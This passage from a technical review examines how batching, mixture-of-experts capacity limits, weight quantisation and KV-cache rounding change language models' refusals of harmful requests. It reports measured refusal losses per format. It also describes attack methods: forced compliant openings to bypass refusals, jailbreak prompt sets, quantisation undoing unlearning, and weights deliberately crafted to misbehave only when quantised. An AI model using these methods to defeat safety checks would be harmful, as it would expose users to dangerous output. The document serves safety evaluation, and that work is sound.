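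Kadadekar chose prompts that had flipped before, so the 40% flip rate in standard mode is not evidence of how often ordinary prompts flip. The more informative result is that 33 of them did not flip this time. The first study ran on a laptop GPU, so prompts that flip on one machine may be stable on another. Of the 22 that did flip, seven flipped in the opposite direction from before.

Few of the 22 involved harmful requests. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 138 Study D Addendum* (2026) lists them as ten bias questions, eight TruthfulQA questions and four jailbreaks. None of the 55 candidates flipped in batch-invariant mode, but the 95% upper limit on the flip rate for such candidates is 6.5%.

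Batch-invariant mode makes answers consistent, but not necessarily safe. In that mode, 19 of the 55 prompts got the lowest score both alone and in a batch. At least eight of these were safety prompts, since only 11 of the 55 tested capability. A model that narrowly favours complying with a harmful request will comply every time in this mode.

### How far the results apply

A flip rate of 0.16% amounts to one or two prompts in a test of 1,000. Flips at that rate could change a refusal rate of 98% by at most 0.16 points, which is less than the sampling error of most tests. They matter much more for a guarantee that the model never helps with a particular request, because a single flip can break it.

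The rate could be higher on other systems. Kadadekar used FP16, but many services use BF16, which rounds more coarsely. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested both formats and FP32 on a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights. Across 32,640 next-token choices, running the sequence in a batch of 32 instead of alone changed the top token 45 times in FP16, 320 times in BF16 and never in FP32. They did not test refusals, but if refusals follow the same pattern, a service using BF16 would have several times as many flips as Kadadekar found.

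In another FP16 run, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found 62 changed tokens, all at points where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. Only 4.3% of all token choices were that close. This fits the small effect on openly harmful requests in Kadadekar's third study, since the top two logits are rarely close at the start of a firm refusal.

A refusal test at a single batch size and prompt length could miss the problem by chance. In their BF16 tests, sequences of 512 tokens gave exactly the same results at every batch size they tried. At 384 tokens, a batch of 32 had no effect, but batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two logits at more than half of the steps.

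Model size is the largest gap in the evidence. Most of Kadadekar's models have 1 to 3 billion weights. Banterhearts also ran three with 7.2 to 14.8 billion but left them out of the pooled results. There seems to be no published replication on a much larger model. Large models might refuse more firmly, which would reduce flips. But they might also reason for thousands of tokens before answering, which would give small differences more chances to change the outcome.

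All the studies used greedy decoding, which is more sensitive to rounding than sampling is. With sampling, a user could still get a harmful answer, but batching would rarely be the cause.

### When requests compete for an expert

Some mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few experts, can depend on other users' requests much more strongly. If too many tokens go to one expert, the others sit idle while it catches up. To avoid this, the operator can limit how many tokens each expert accepts. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) defines the limit as

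C = γ × N̄

where N̄ is the average number of tokens per expert and γ is a factor that the operator chooses.

Suppose a batch contains 64 tokens, a layer has 8 experts, and each token goes to one expert. The average is 8 tokens per expert, so with γ = 1.25 each expert accepts at most 10. If the router sends 13 tokens to the same expert, three are over the limit. The server may drop the last three of the 13 in batch order or choose three at random. The dropped tokens have no second-choice expert, so no expert in that layer processes them.

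The same request can then lose a token in one batch and keep it in another, because the content of the other requests determines which experts fill up. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) contrasts this with models that have no expert layers, where the calculations for one request cannot affect those for another. Rounding is a minor exception, because it depends on the size of the batch. Losing an expert's whole contribution could also change an answer even when the model's top options were not close to tied. Batch-invariant kernels would not prevent this, because they make rounding consistent but do not stop full experts from dropping tokens.

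How many tokens are dropped depends on the capacity limit and the routing method. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) explains that a capacity factor above 1 leaves room for some imbalance, while a factor below 1 always causes some tokens to be dropped. In another routing method, each expert picks a fixed number of tokens from the batch, so requests compete even when traffic is light. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) reports that about 15% of tokens were commonly dropped with 16 to 32 experts, and that experts picking their own tokens could leave out more than 40% in some layers when there were hundreds of experts. These rates come from research models and do not show how often current services drop tokens.

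These models can be served without expert limits. *Capacity-Aware Inference* proposes the limits as an addition to ordinary inference, in which an overloaded expert processes all its tokens. In the Feynman test, all 1,000 answers from a mixture-of-experts model became identical once the kernels were batch-invariant, which suggests that the server dropped no tokens, or too few to matter. It is unclear which current commercial services use expert limits, and callers cannot find out from the request settings described earlier.

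Kadadekar tested the effect of other users' requests only on conventional models, so the results don't cover competition for experts. An operator could test for it by turning on batch-invariant kernels and sending the same harmful prompts with different requests in the batch. If the answers changed, this competition would be a likely cause, and the operator could confirm it by raising the limit until no tokens were dropped.

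## Quantised weights: what fewer bits do to answers and refusals

Quantisation changes a model's weights, whereas batching changes only the rounding during each calculation. Quantisation usually happens before the model starts serving, so every request uses the same altered weights. It also tends to flip more answers. In comparisons by Kübler and colleagues, an 8-bit build flipped at least three times as many benchmark answers as a change of GPUs or serving software.

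Most tests of refusal have used 4-bit builds, which are small enough to run on a laptop or phone. Often a third party makes such a build with a single command, and the model's developer never tests it.

### Rounding a group of weights to 4 bits

Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, and a model has billions of different weights. The software therefore divides the weights into small groups, often of 32 or 64, and gives each group its own 16 levels. Take a group of eight weights that runs from −0.30 to 0.45. Sixteen evenly spaced levels have 15 gaps between them, so

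step = (0.45 − (−0.30)) / 15 = 0.05

The software moves each weight to the nearest level and stores the number of that level.

| Weight | Stored number | Value after rounding | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| −0.11 | 4 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 0.06 | 7 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| 0.13 | 9 | 0.15 | +0.02 |
| 0.18 | 10 | 0.20 | +0.02 |
| 0.27 | 11 | 0.25 | −0.02 |
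| 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 | 0 |

To recover a weight, the server computes −0.30 + 0.05 × the stored number, so it must also store the group's lowest value and step, usually at 16 bits each. Groups of 64 weights therefore take 4 + 32/64 = 4.5 bits per weight, and groups of 32 take 5.

Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, here 0.025, but one unusually large weight makes the step coarser for the whole group. If the last weight were 1.20 instead of 0.45, the step would be 0.10, and 0.06 and 0.13 would both round to 0.10. Smaller groups confine this damage to fewer weights. Eight bits give 256 levels, which makes the step 17 times smaller than at 4 bits.

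The effect on an answer depends on the inputs. A layer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the products. If all eight inputs are 1, the errors in the table cancel and the sum is exactly right. If the fifth and sixth inputs are 10 and the others are 1, the sum is 3.85 instead of 3.49. The same build can therefore process one prompt almost perfectly and another badly.

### How the formats differ

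The table shows the simplest method, *round-to-nearest*. The other common methods differ in how they round the weights or space the levels.

*AWQ* runs sample text through the model to find the weights that are applied to large inputs. It multiplies those weights by a factor before rounding and builds the inverse factor into a neighbouring layer, so that the product stays the same. In the example, doubling 0.13 and 0.18 gives 0.26 and 0.36, which round to 0.25 and 0.35. Undoing the doubling gives effective weights of 0.125 and 0.175, so the error in each weight falls from 0.02 to 0.005.

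*GPTQ* also uses sample text. It rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the errors so far. After rounding 0.13 up to 0.15, it might lower 0.18 to 0.16, which then rounds to 0.15. The errors of +0.02 and −0.03 largely cancel if the two weights' inputs tend to rise and fall together.

*GGUF* is the file format of llama.cpp, an engine for running models on personal computers. Its many variants have names such as Q4_K_M, where 4 is the approximate number of bits per weight, K marks a family of rounding schemes that also quantise the groups' scales, and M stands for a medium-sized mixture in which some matrices keep more bits. Q8_0 is a simpler 8-bit variant.

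*MXFP4* stores each weight as a 4-bit floating-point number. Before scaling, the possible values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives, with smaller gaps near zero. Each block of 32 weights shares a scale that must be a power of two.

Kaya compared the errors that some of these methods made on two models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for errors with the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity between GPTQ's errors and those of round-to-nearest was about 0.3, and for MXFP4 it was about 0.1. Two builds labelled "4-bit" can therefore contain almost unrelated errors.

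The methods are much more alike in which texts they degrade. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 3-bit and 4-bit methods on models of 7 to 70 billion weights, and found an average correlation of 0.82 between the errors that different methods made on the same examples. The size of the error therefore depends partly on the input and the original model.

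### Why accuracy stays flat while answers flip

Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues showed in *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024) that a quantised model can change many individual answers while its accuracy hardly moves. An example comes from *Chinese Decision* (2026), which presents three small models that choose between candidate answers in a single pass. On 307,900 decisions, their Q8_0 builds picked a different candidate from the BF16 originals about 1% of the time. Between 948 and 1,240 decisions went from right to wrong, and a number in the same range went from wrong to right, so the gains and losses almost cancelled.

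Some of this churn would occur with any change to how the model is served. In a check of 1,200 decisions by the largest of the three models, switching the software while keeping BF16 changed 10 choices, and switching from BF16 to Q8_0 in the same software also changed 10.

The gains and losses cancel because most flips are close calls. Call the lead of the top answer's score over the next one the *margin*. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) treats quantisation as adding random noise with standard deviation σ to each margin m, which gives

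probability of a flip = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of σ flips 16% of the time, one of 2σ about 2%, and one of 3σ about 0.1%. The paper tests this on reward models, which score answers so that a developer can pick the better of two. In 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, at least 88.9% of the flips had margins below 2σ. The original model is often wrong on such close calls too, so a flip may well correct a mistake.

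Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, describe the change differently. As *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) restates their result, quantisation shrinks margins in a roughly linear way:

new margin ≈ c × old margin + b

where c is usually below 1. Once fitted, the formula predicts how often 16 language models flip. Kaya adds that Wu and colleagues found different effects on different kinds of decision.

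Shrinking the margin cannot flip a response by itself, because a positive margin multiplied by 0.8 is still positive. A flip requires an offset b or some scatter around the line. If the margin is the lead of refusing over complying, scatter flips prompts in both directions and mostly produces churn. A negative b pushes every prompt towards compliance, which produces a shift.

*Sirius-Tiamat* tests the formula on a model that makes yes-or-no style decisions in one pass. The results fit the noise account better than the shrinking account.

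| Bits | Slope c | Scatter around the line | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.01 | 0.74 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 1.01 | 1.30 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 2.47 | 15.3% |

The slope stays near 1 down to 4 bits, while the scatter grows by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 with each bit removed below 6. This is close to the expected factor of 2, since removing a bit doubles the rounding step. A result from one model, which is not a chat model, cannot refute a result from 16. In both accounts, decisions with small margins flip first. 91% of the time, a decision that flipped at 4 bits had a smaller original margin than one that did not.

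For refusals, this suggests that quantisation should matter most where the model only just refuses. *QuantiBias* (2026) found that models kept refusing overtly harmful requests as the number of bits fell, while social bias in their open-ended answers got worse. The paper suggests that training directly rewards such refusals and gives them wide margins, which is consistent with its measurements but not proven. If the narrowest margin is 4σ, fewer than 1 in 30,000 such decisions should flip. However, the audit described next found much larger losses.

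### Good quality scores, lost refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) asks whether a quality check on a build can replace a safety test. The audit covers 51 builds of six models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Six builds served as baselines, in FP16 where available and otherwise in the highest precision tested. The other 45 were 34 GGUF builds, ranging from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, and 11 4-bit builds, of which five used AWQ and six used GPTQ.

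Each build answered 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The quality scores measured how coherent the answers were and how closely they matched reference answers in wording (ROUGE-L) and meaning (BERTScore). Kadadekar called a build a hidden danger if its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while its quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the baseline. Nine builds met this definition.

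| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore, points | Change in refusal rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

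Seven of the nine are among the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. Both Qwen2.5-1.5B builds in these formats lost quality as well as safety, so a quality check would have caught them. A Q2_K build of Mistral-7B fell just outside the definition, with a quality loss of 2.1 points and a refusal loss of 11.4 points.

The GGUF builds with more bits did much better. When a language model judged the responses, no Q5_K_M, Q6_K or Q8_0 build changed the refusal rate by more than 2.7 points. Q4_K_M builds also stayed within 2.7 points, but Kadadekar rejected one of the six after cross-checking its other safety results. The largest changes were 8.2 points for Q3_K_S and 16.4 for Q2_K.

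*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) also found failures at the low end of this range. Three Polish-focused models of 7 to 11 billion weights were tested on 67 tool-use tasks, and all three collapsed between Q3_K_M and Q2_K. The AWQ and GPTQ failures in the audit are more surprising because those builds use 4 bits, well above that point.

Quality measures could not have predicted the losses, because their correlation with safety measures differed between models. Kadadekar tested 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, and every pairing correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. Changes in how refusals begin were a better predictor. Builds that stopped opening their refusals with the same few phrases had often lost refusals too. A score based on such changes flagged all nine hidden dangers and the near miss, while clearing 23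 of the 45 quantised builds. But Kadadekar set the score's weights and thresholds on these same builds, so it needs testing on others.

The same changes in wording also affect the measurements. The refusal losses in the table cannot all come from the judge, because the table includes a loss of 68.2 points and the judge's largest change for any GPTQ build was 51.4. They probably come from a program that looks for standard refusal phrases, which may miss refusals worded differently. For one Q4_K_M build, the program's and the judge's refusal rates differed by 65 points.

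But the losses are unlikely to be only an artefact of wording, because the judge's labels show changes of more than 50 points in at least one AWQ build and one GPTQ build. Kadadekar also had a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and all ten builds kept their classification, though no human checked the labels.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

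Kaya tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The standard 4-bit builds used round-to-nearest quantisation in groups of 64 weights. Kaya compared each build with the original model running in the same software. He used greedy decoding except in a separate test of sampling.

The first test gave the models 562 harmful requests with a *forced start*. Kaya began each reply with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, taken from a copy of the model modified not to refuse, and the build under test continued from there. This measures how easily a user can bypass a refusal. The second test gave the models 400 jailbreak prompts with a *free start*, meaning they generated the whole reply themselves. The table shows the changes in harmful or compliant answers, as judged by a language model.

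| Model | 8-bit, forced start | 4-bit, forced start | 4-bit, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | **+6.2** | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2 | 0.0 | **−10.3** |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

The 8-bit builds, which are the null comparison described earlier, flipped 3% to 10% of the labels. The 4-bit builds flipped 8% to 18.5%, and the two shifts in bold were significant.

Under a forced start, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers to 24.2% of the requests, up from 18.0%. Sixty-eight answers became harmful, while 33 stopped being harmful. The increase estimated from the human labels was 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). The cut-off answers and small labelled sample described earlier make the size of the increase much less certain than its direction.

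By contrast, 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer of the jailbreak prompts, 34.8%, down from 45.0%. Of the 67 responses that flipped, 54 changed from compliance to non-compliance. The 8-bit build's compliance fell by 1.3 points on the same prompts, which was not significant.

The build seems to have become warier of the jailbreak style, but it had not become better at recognising harm. It refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in that style, up from 9.5%, while its refusals of ordinary safe questions hardly changed. Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

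Each shift appeared in only one of the two tests, so a provider that ran only one would have missed the shift in one of the models. Forcing Llama-3.2-3B to begin its answers to the jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is" removed its shift, which suggests that the 4-bit build mainly changed how the model opened its replies. Qwen2.5-3B showed no shift on those prompts with or without that opening, so its shift may appear only with a strongly compliant opening or a different kind of request.

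A third result is a reason to be cautious about small tests. On an initial set of 200 jailbreak prompts, the compliance rate of 4-bit Qwen3-4B was 10 percentage points higher than the original's. On the 400 new prompts, the difference fell to 3.8 points and was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

General damage to the model doesn't explain the shifts. Kaya measured how much probability each build gave to the original model's answers to harmless questions. In the standard 4-bit builds, the typical probability per token fell by about 13% for Qwen2.5-3B and 4% for Llama-3.2-3B, yet Llama had the larger shift by the judge's labels. Among Qwen2.5-3B's working builds, the MXFP4 build had the largest drop, 23%, but it did not shift under a forced start. Instead, in 10.5% of its answers to harmless prompts, it ran on and wrote the user's next message.

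### Does the size of the error matter, or its pattern?

Any change to the weights as large as 4-bit rounding might push a given model in the same direction. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, might become more cautious whenever its weights are changed that much. Kaya tested this by creating artificial errors of the same size as the rounding errors.

For each weight, the real error E is the rounded value minus the original. In the earlier example, 0.13 became 0.15, so E is +0.02. A *mirrored* error reverses the sign and gives 0.11. *Shuffled* errors are the real errors reassigned to different weights within each group. *Gaussian* errors are random noise with the same overall size as the real errors. *Scaled* errors are the real errors made smaller or larger, so half the error gives 0.14 and double gives 0.17.

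As a check, Kaya added the real errors to the BF16 weights and ran the result as an unquantised model. It reproduced both shifts, at +4.8 and −10.7 points, so the altered weights caused them, not the 4-bit software.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
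| Double the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The effect of an error depended on more than its size. In both models, the mirrored errors caused a shift in the opposite direction to the real error's, while the shifts from the shuffled and Gaussian errors of the same size averaged close to zero. Neither mirrored shift was significant by itself, but both differed clearly from the real build's. Scaling the real error changed the shift almost in proportion.

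The comparison also allows a rough division of each shift. The part that reverses with the sign of the error is half the difference between the real and mirrored results:

(−10.3 − 3.7) / 2 = −7.0 points for Llama-3.2-3B

The remaining −3.3 points do not reverse and could be a general response to disturbance. All three shuffled errors also made Llama more cautious, by an average of 4.8 points, almost half the real shift. The evidence for a purely error-specific effect is therefore weaker for Llama than for Qwen.

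With only six random errors per model, it is also unclear whether real rounding is unusual. Llama's random results have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real build is about 9 points from their average, a gap that another random error might also produce. Kaya's interval for that difference, −12.3 to −5.9, accounts for the choice of prompts but not for the small number of random errors. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that different errors of equal size have different effects, so a test of one 4-bit build is weak evidence about another.

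At half the real error, the typical probability per token fell by only 0.5%, which a routine quality check would probably miss, but Llama-3.2-3B was already 5.8 points less compliant.

Builds from other software also varied. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B (+4.8 points) but not in Llama (+1.0). Q4_K_M produced no significant shift in either model, although it flipped 15.8% of Qwen2.5-3B's labels and 11.5% of Llama's. Its extra bits do not explain the lack of a significant shift in Qwen2.5-3B, because a round-to-nearest build with the same 5 bits per weight still produced a shift of +4.1 points. These results are compatible with the finding by Chang and colleagues that methods do the most damage on the same inputs, because different methods can damage the same inputs and still push the answers in different directions.

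Measuring a model's internal values might avoid the need to collect and label answers, but in two studies these measurements did not reliably track changes in refusals. Both studies looked at the *refusal direction*, a pattern in those values that goes with refusing. In Kaya's tests, 4-bit rounding moved Qwen2.5-3B away from this pattern, but several other builds of the model moved nearly as far without becoming more compliant. Kadadekar found that the direction itself was almost unchanged (cosine above 0.97) in every AWQ and GPTQ build, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

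*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such mismatches may arise because a model can represent a request as dangerous and comply anyway. Before the model writes anything, the paper's method compares how strongly danger-related words appear in the model's internal state for harmful and harmless prompts. This could help diagnose a failure, but given these mismatches, a provider still needs to read the answers.

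### Why two studies of the same model disagree

The two studies disagree most directly about Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ each lowered its refusal rate by more than 20 points, while Kaya found no shift with AWQ and slightly less compliance with GPTQ.

| | Kadadekar | Kaya |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | openly harmful requests and jailbreaks | 400 jailbreaks |
| Tools | AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ | mlx-lm |
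| Question for the judge | did the model refuse? | did the answer do what the user asked? |
| AWQ | refusal −22.7 points | compliance +1.0 (−3.0 to +4.8) |
| GPTQ | refusal −20.9 points | compliance −5.2 (−9.2 to −1.2) |

Chance cannot explain a gap this large. The changes in Kadadekar's table are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests that the refusal rate covers the 100 openly harmful prompts and 120 jailbreaks among the 468 safety prompts. A fall of 22.7 points would then be a net loss of 50 refusals out of 220 prompts.

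The prompts could account for some of the gap. Kaya tested the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama only with jailbreaks, so those builds might have failed on openly harmful requests. But the standard 4-bit build became slightly safer on such requests, giving harmful answers to 4.4% of them, down from 6.4%. On the margin account, openly harmful requests should also be the last to flip.

Kadadekar's phrase-matching program checked for refusals, while Kaya's judge checked for compliance. If a damaged model answers a request for bomb-making instructions with a rambling paragraph about chemistry class, it has neither refused nor helped, so the program would record a lost refusal and the judge would record no compliance. A 20-point fall in refusals can therefore mean a smaller rise in harmful answers, and reading the replies would show how much smaller.

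The software may be the most important difference between the two studies. Kaya compared the AWQ and GPTQ builds with a BF16 original in the same engine, and the llama.cpp builds with a separate BF16 baseline in llama.cpp. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds through Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, and the AWQ and GPTQ builds through their own tools. If the baseline also ran in Ollama, the loss measured for AWQ and GPTQ includes the effect of any difference in how the tools prepared the prompt. For example, a missing chat template can make a model continue a request as text instead of answering it.

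Two of the results look more like the effect of a difference in prompts than of rounding. AWQ and GPTQ raised the BERTScore of Llama-3.2-1B by 8.3 and 8.5 points. There is no obvious reason why coarser weights should improve a model's answers, let alone by nearly the same amount under two methods whose errors differ. Each model's loss of refusals was also similar under both methods. But the quality of Llama-3.2-3B's answers hardly changed, so there is no comparable sign of a difference in prompts for that model. The builds may also differ, because AWQ and GPTQ depend on their sample text and settings, and different rounding errors can have different effects.

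Other studies make it unlikely that AWQ generally destroys refusals. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models in FP16, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ at six temperatures. Six language models judged the answers, about 322,000 in total. For seven of the nine models, the 4-bit version answered harmful requests no more often than the FP16 version. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

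Prasad and Pal also found that quantisation and high-temperature sampling generally did not make each other's effects worse. Temperature affected the stability of individual answers more than quantisation did, and in vulnerable models up to 53% of decisions varied at temperature 1. Kaya's sampling test fits this. With a forced start, two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the original disagreed with a run of the 4-bit build on 19.4%.

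Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested the largest set of builds in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*. Kaya reports that they audited 66 quantised variants, checked their judge against human labels, and found no method that was consistently the safest. This is evidence against ranking Q4_K_M as safe and AWQ as dangerous, even though both Kadadekar and Kaya got reassuring results for Q4_K_M.

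Kadadekar's figures are good evidence that quality scores can miss a serious loss of refusals in a build as deployed, but not of how much AWQ or GPTQ rounding reduces refusals in general. To check whether rounding caused the 20-point loss, a tester could run Kadadekar's AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B and the unquantised model in the same engine, send both the same token IDs, and have people read the replies. If the loss remained, rounding would be the cause.

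### Knowledge that comes back

Quantisation can also undo *unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove specific knowledge, such as how to culture a dangerous virus. Unlearning usually changes the weights only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of what the model has learned. For example, if it raises a weight from 0.13 to 0.135 and the 4-bit build rounds to the nearest 0.05, both values become 0.15 and the change is lost.

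If unlearning moved every weight by 0.005 and quantisation rounded weights to levels 0.05 apart, about nine in ten weights would round to the same level as before, and the rest would move a full step. The average change would survive, but the precise pattern that suppressed the knowledge might not. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* describes this problem. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites that paper and proposes a quantisation method meant to preserve refusals. A developer who states that a model cannot supply certain knowledge therefore needs to retest that claim on every low-bit build.

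Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone can also deliberately prepare weights that behave well at full precision and misbehave only once quantised. If weights come from an untrusted source, passing tests at full precision therefore doesn't show that a quantised copy is safe.

### Large models and data-centre formats

Almost all the refusal results above come from models with 1 to 7 billion weights, in formats popular on personal computers. Commercial services run much larger models on data-centre GPUs. Common low-bit formats there include *FP8*, an 8-bit floating-point format, and *NVFP4*, Nvidia's 4-bit format. There seems to be no published test of how FP8 or NVFP4 weights affect refusals.

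The good results for 8-bit builds may not hold for FP8. Kaya's 8-bit builds used 256 evenly spaced levels per group, which limits every error in the example group to about 0.0015. The usual FP8 format for weights has 3 mantissa bits. Without further scaling, its neighbouring values between 0.25 and 0.5 are about 0.031 apart, so a weight in that range can move by up to 0.016. That is about ten times the 8-bit limit and not far below the 4-bit limit of 0.025. FP8 is much finer for small weights, so its overall error lies between those of the 8-bit and 4-bit builds. Nobody has shown where in that range refusals begin to change.

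Data-centre formats often round the *activations*, the values that pass between layers, as well as the weights. The closest evidence is from *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), which tested models' refusals under random changes to the prompt, such as deleted characters. Rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits kept safety intact, while 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations tended to reduce it, by 10.5% for Llama 3. The models tested are now at least two years old.

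Evidence on large models is similarly indirect. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested refusals in models with up to 72 billion weights, but they quantised the KV cache rather than the weights. Chang and colleagues included 70-billion-weight models but measured errors on text. Kübler and colleagues measured the accuracy of their 8-bit build of Llama-3.3-70B.

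As with batching, larger models could be more or less stable than the small ones in these tests. An operator who serves a larger model in FP8 or NVFP4 cannot look up the effect on refusals, and so has to compare the quantised model with the original on both openly harmful requests and jailbreaks.

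## Caches and speculative decoding

An operator can change a model's answers without changing its weights by rounding the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. Operators can also discard part of the cache, reuse it for other requests, or have a smaller model guess the next tokens. Some of these shortcuts would leave the distribution of answers unchanged in exact arithmetic, while others change it by design.

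| Shortcut | What the server stores or guesses | Same distribution in exact arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised KV cache | keys and values in fewer bits | no |
| Compressed KV cache | only some of the keys and values | no |
| Prefix caching | keys and values of a repeated opening | yes |
| Semantic caching | whole answers | no |
| Speculative decoding, standard rule | the next few tokens | yes |
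| Speculative decoding, relaxed rule | the next few tokens | no |

### Rounding the KV cache

Xu and colleagues tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, using greedy decoding. They kept the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the keys and values. A classifier labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and its labels matched human annotators' on 94% of 200 sampled answers. The table shows the share of each model's original refusals that turned into compliance on AdvBench, a set of 520 openly harmful requests.

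| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

At 8 bits no model lost more than 3.2% of its refusals, and at 2 bits every model lost at least half. In between, results varied by model. Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals had already collapsed at 4 bits, while Gemma-2-9B's were almost unaffected at 3 bits.

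These percentages count only lost refusals, not new ones. The study also used 320 prompts from HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, and the paper prints two columns of flips for them. An appendix defines "Flip Rate" as a share of all prompts and "ConditionalFlip" as a share of the original refusals, but the two columns contain the same numbers. For DeepSeek-7B at 4 bits, both give 13.3%. This can't be a share of all 320 prompts, because 13.3% of 320 is 42.6, which isn't a whole number of prompts, but it matches 22 of the 166 prompts that the model originally refused. Both columns must therefore show the share of refusals lost, and the number of new refusals can be calculated from the overall rates.

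| Model and cache format | Refused before | Refused after | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, 8 bits | 120 | 116 | 12 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-7B, 4 bits | 166 | 159 | 22 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 bits | 209 | 245 | 25 | 61 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 200 | 58 | 171 | 29 |

DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate fell only from 51.9% to 49.7%, although 37 prompts flipped. Of these, 22 went from refusal to compliance and 15 went the other way, a difference that could easily be chance (p is about 0.3). Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 65.3% to 76.6%, yet it complied with 12.0% of the requests it had refused before. Its refusal rate on harmless requests that look dangerous also rose, from 7.6% to 30.4%, so the extra refusals don't show better judgement.

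The same arithmetic weakens one of the paper's main examples. Xu and colleagues describe Mistral-7B as silently losing 15.2% of its refusals at 4 bits, while its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, rose by only 3%. On AdvBench the model lost 50 refusals but gained 44, so its refusal rate fell by 1.2 percentage points. The 50 lost refusals would matter for a guarantee about particular prompts, but they are not evidence of a general loss of safety.

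Qwen-2.5-7B's collapse is real, but anyone monitoring quality would notice it. At 4 bits, its perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 45,000, a level at which models normally produce nonsense. It also appeared to refuse 97% of harmless requests but only 10% of AdvBench's harmful ones. This combination is strange, and the classifier may have misread garbled answers. However, the human annotators, who were told to count garbled text as a refusal, found almost the same rate of lost refusals in their sample.

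### Which formats do services use?

Research on cache compression often aims for 2 to 4 bits. *Unified AI Gateway* (2026) lists several such methods with little or no reported loss of quality, including one reported as "quality-neutral" at 3.5 bits per channel. Serving engines offer 8-bit formats, and Xu and colleagues call an FP8 cache in vLLM a standard deployment setting. They cite no survey of what services use, and the providers' documentation discussed earlier does not specify a cache format.

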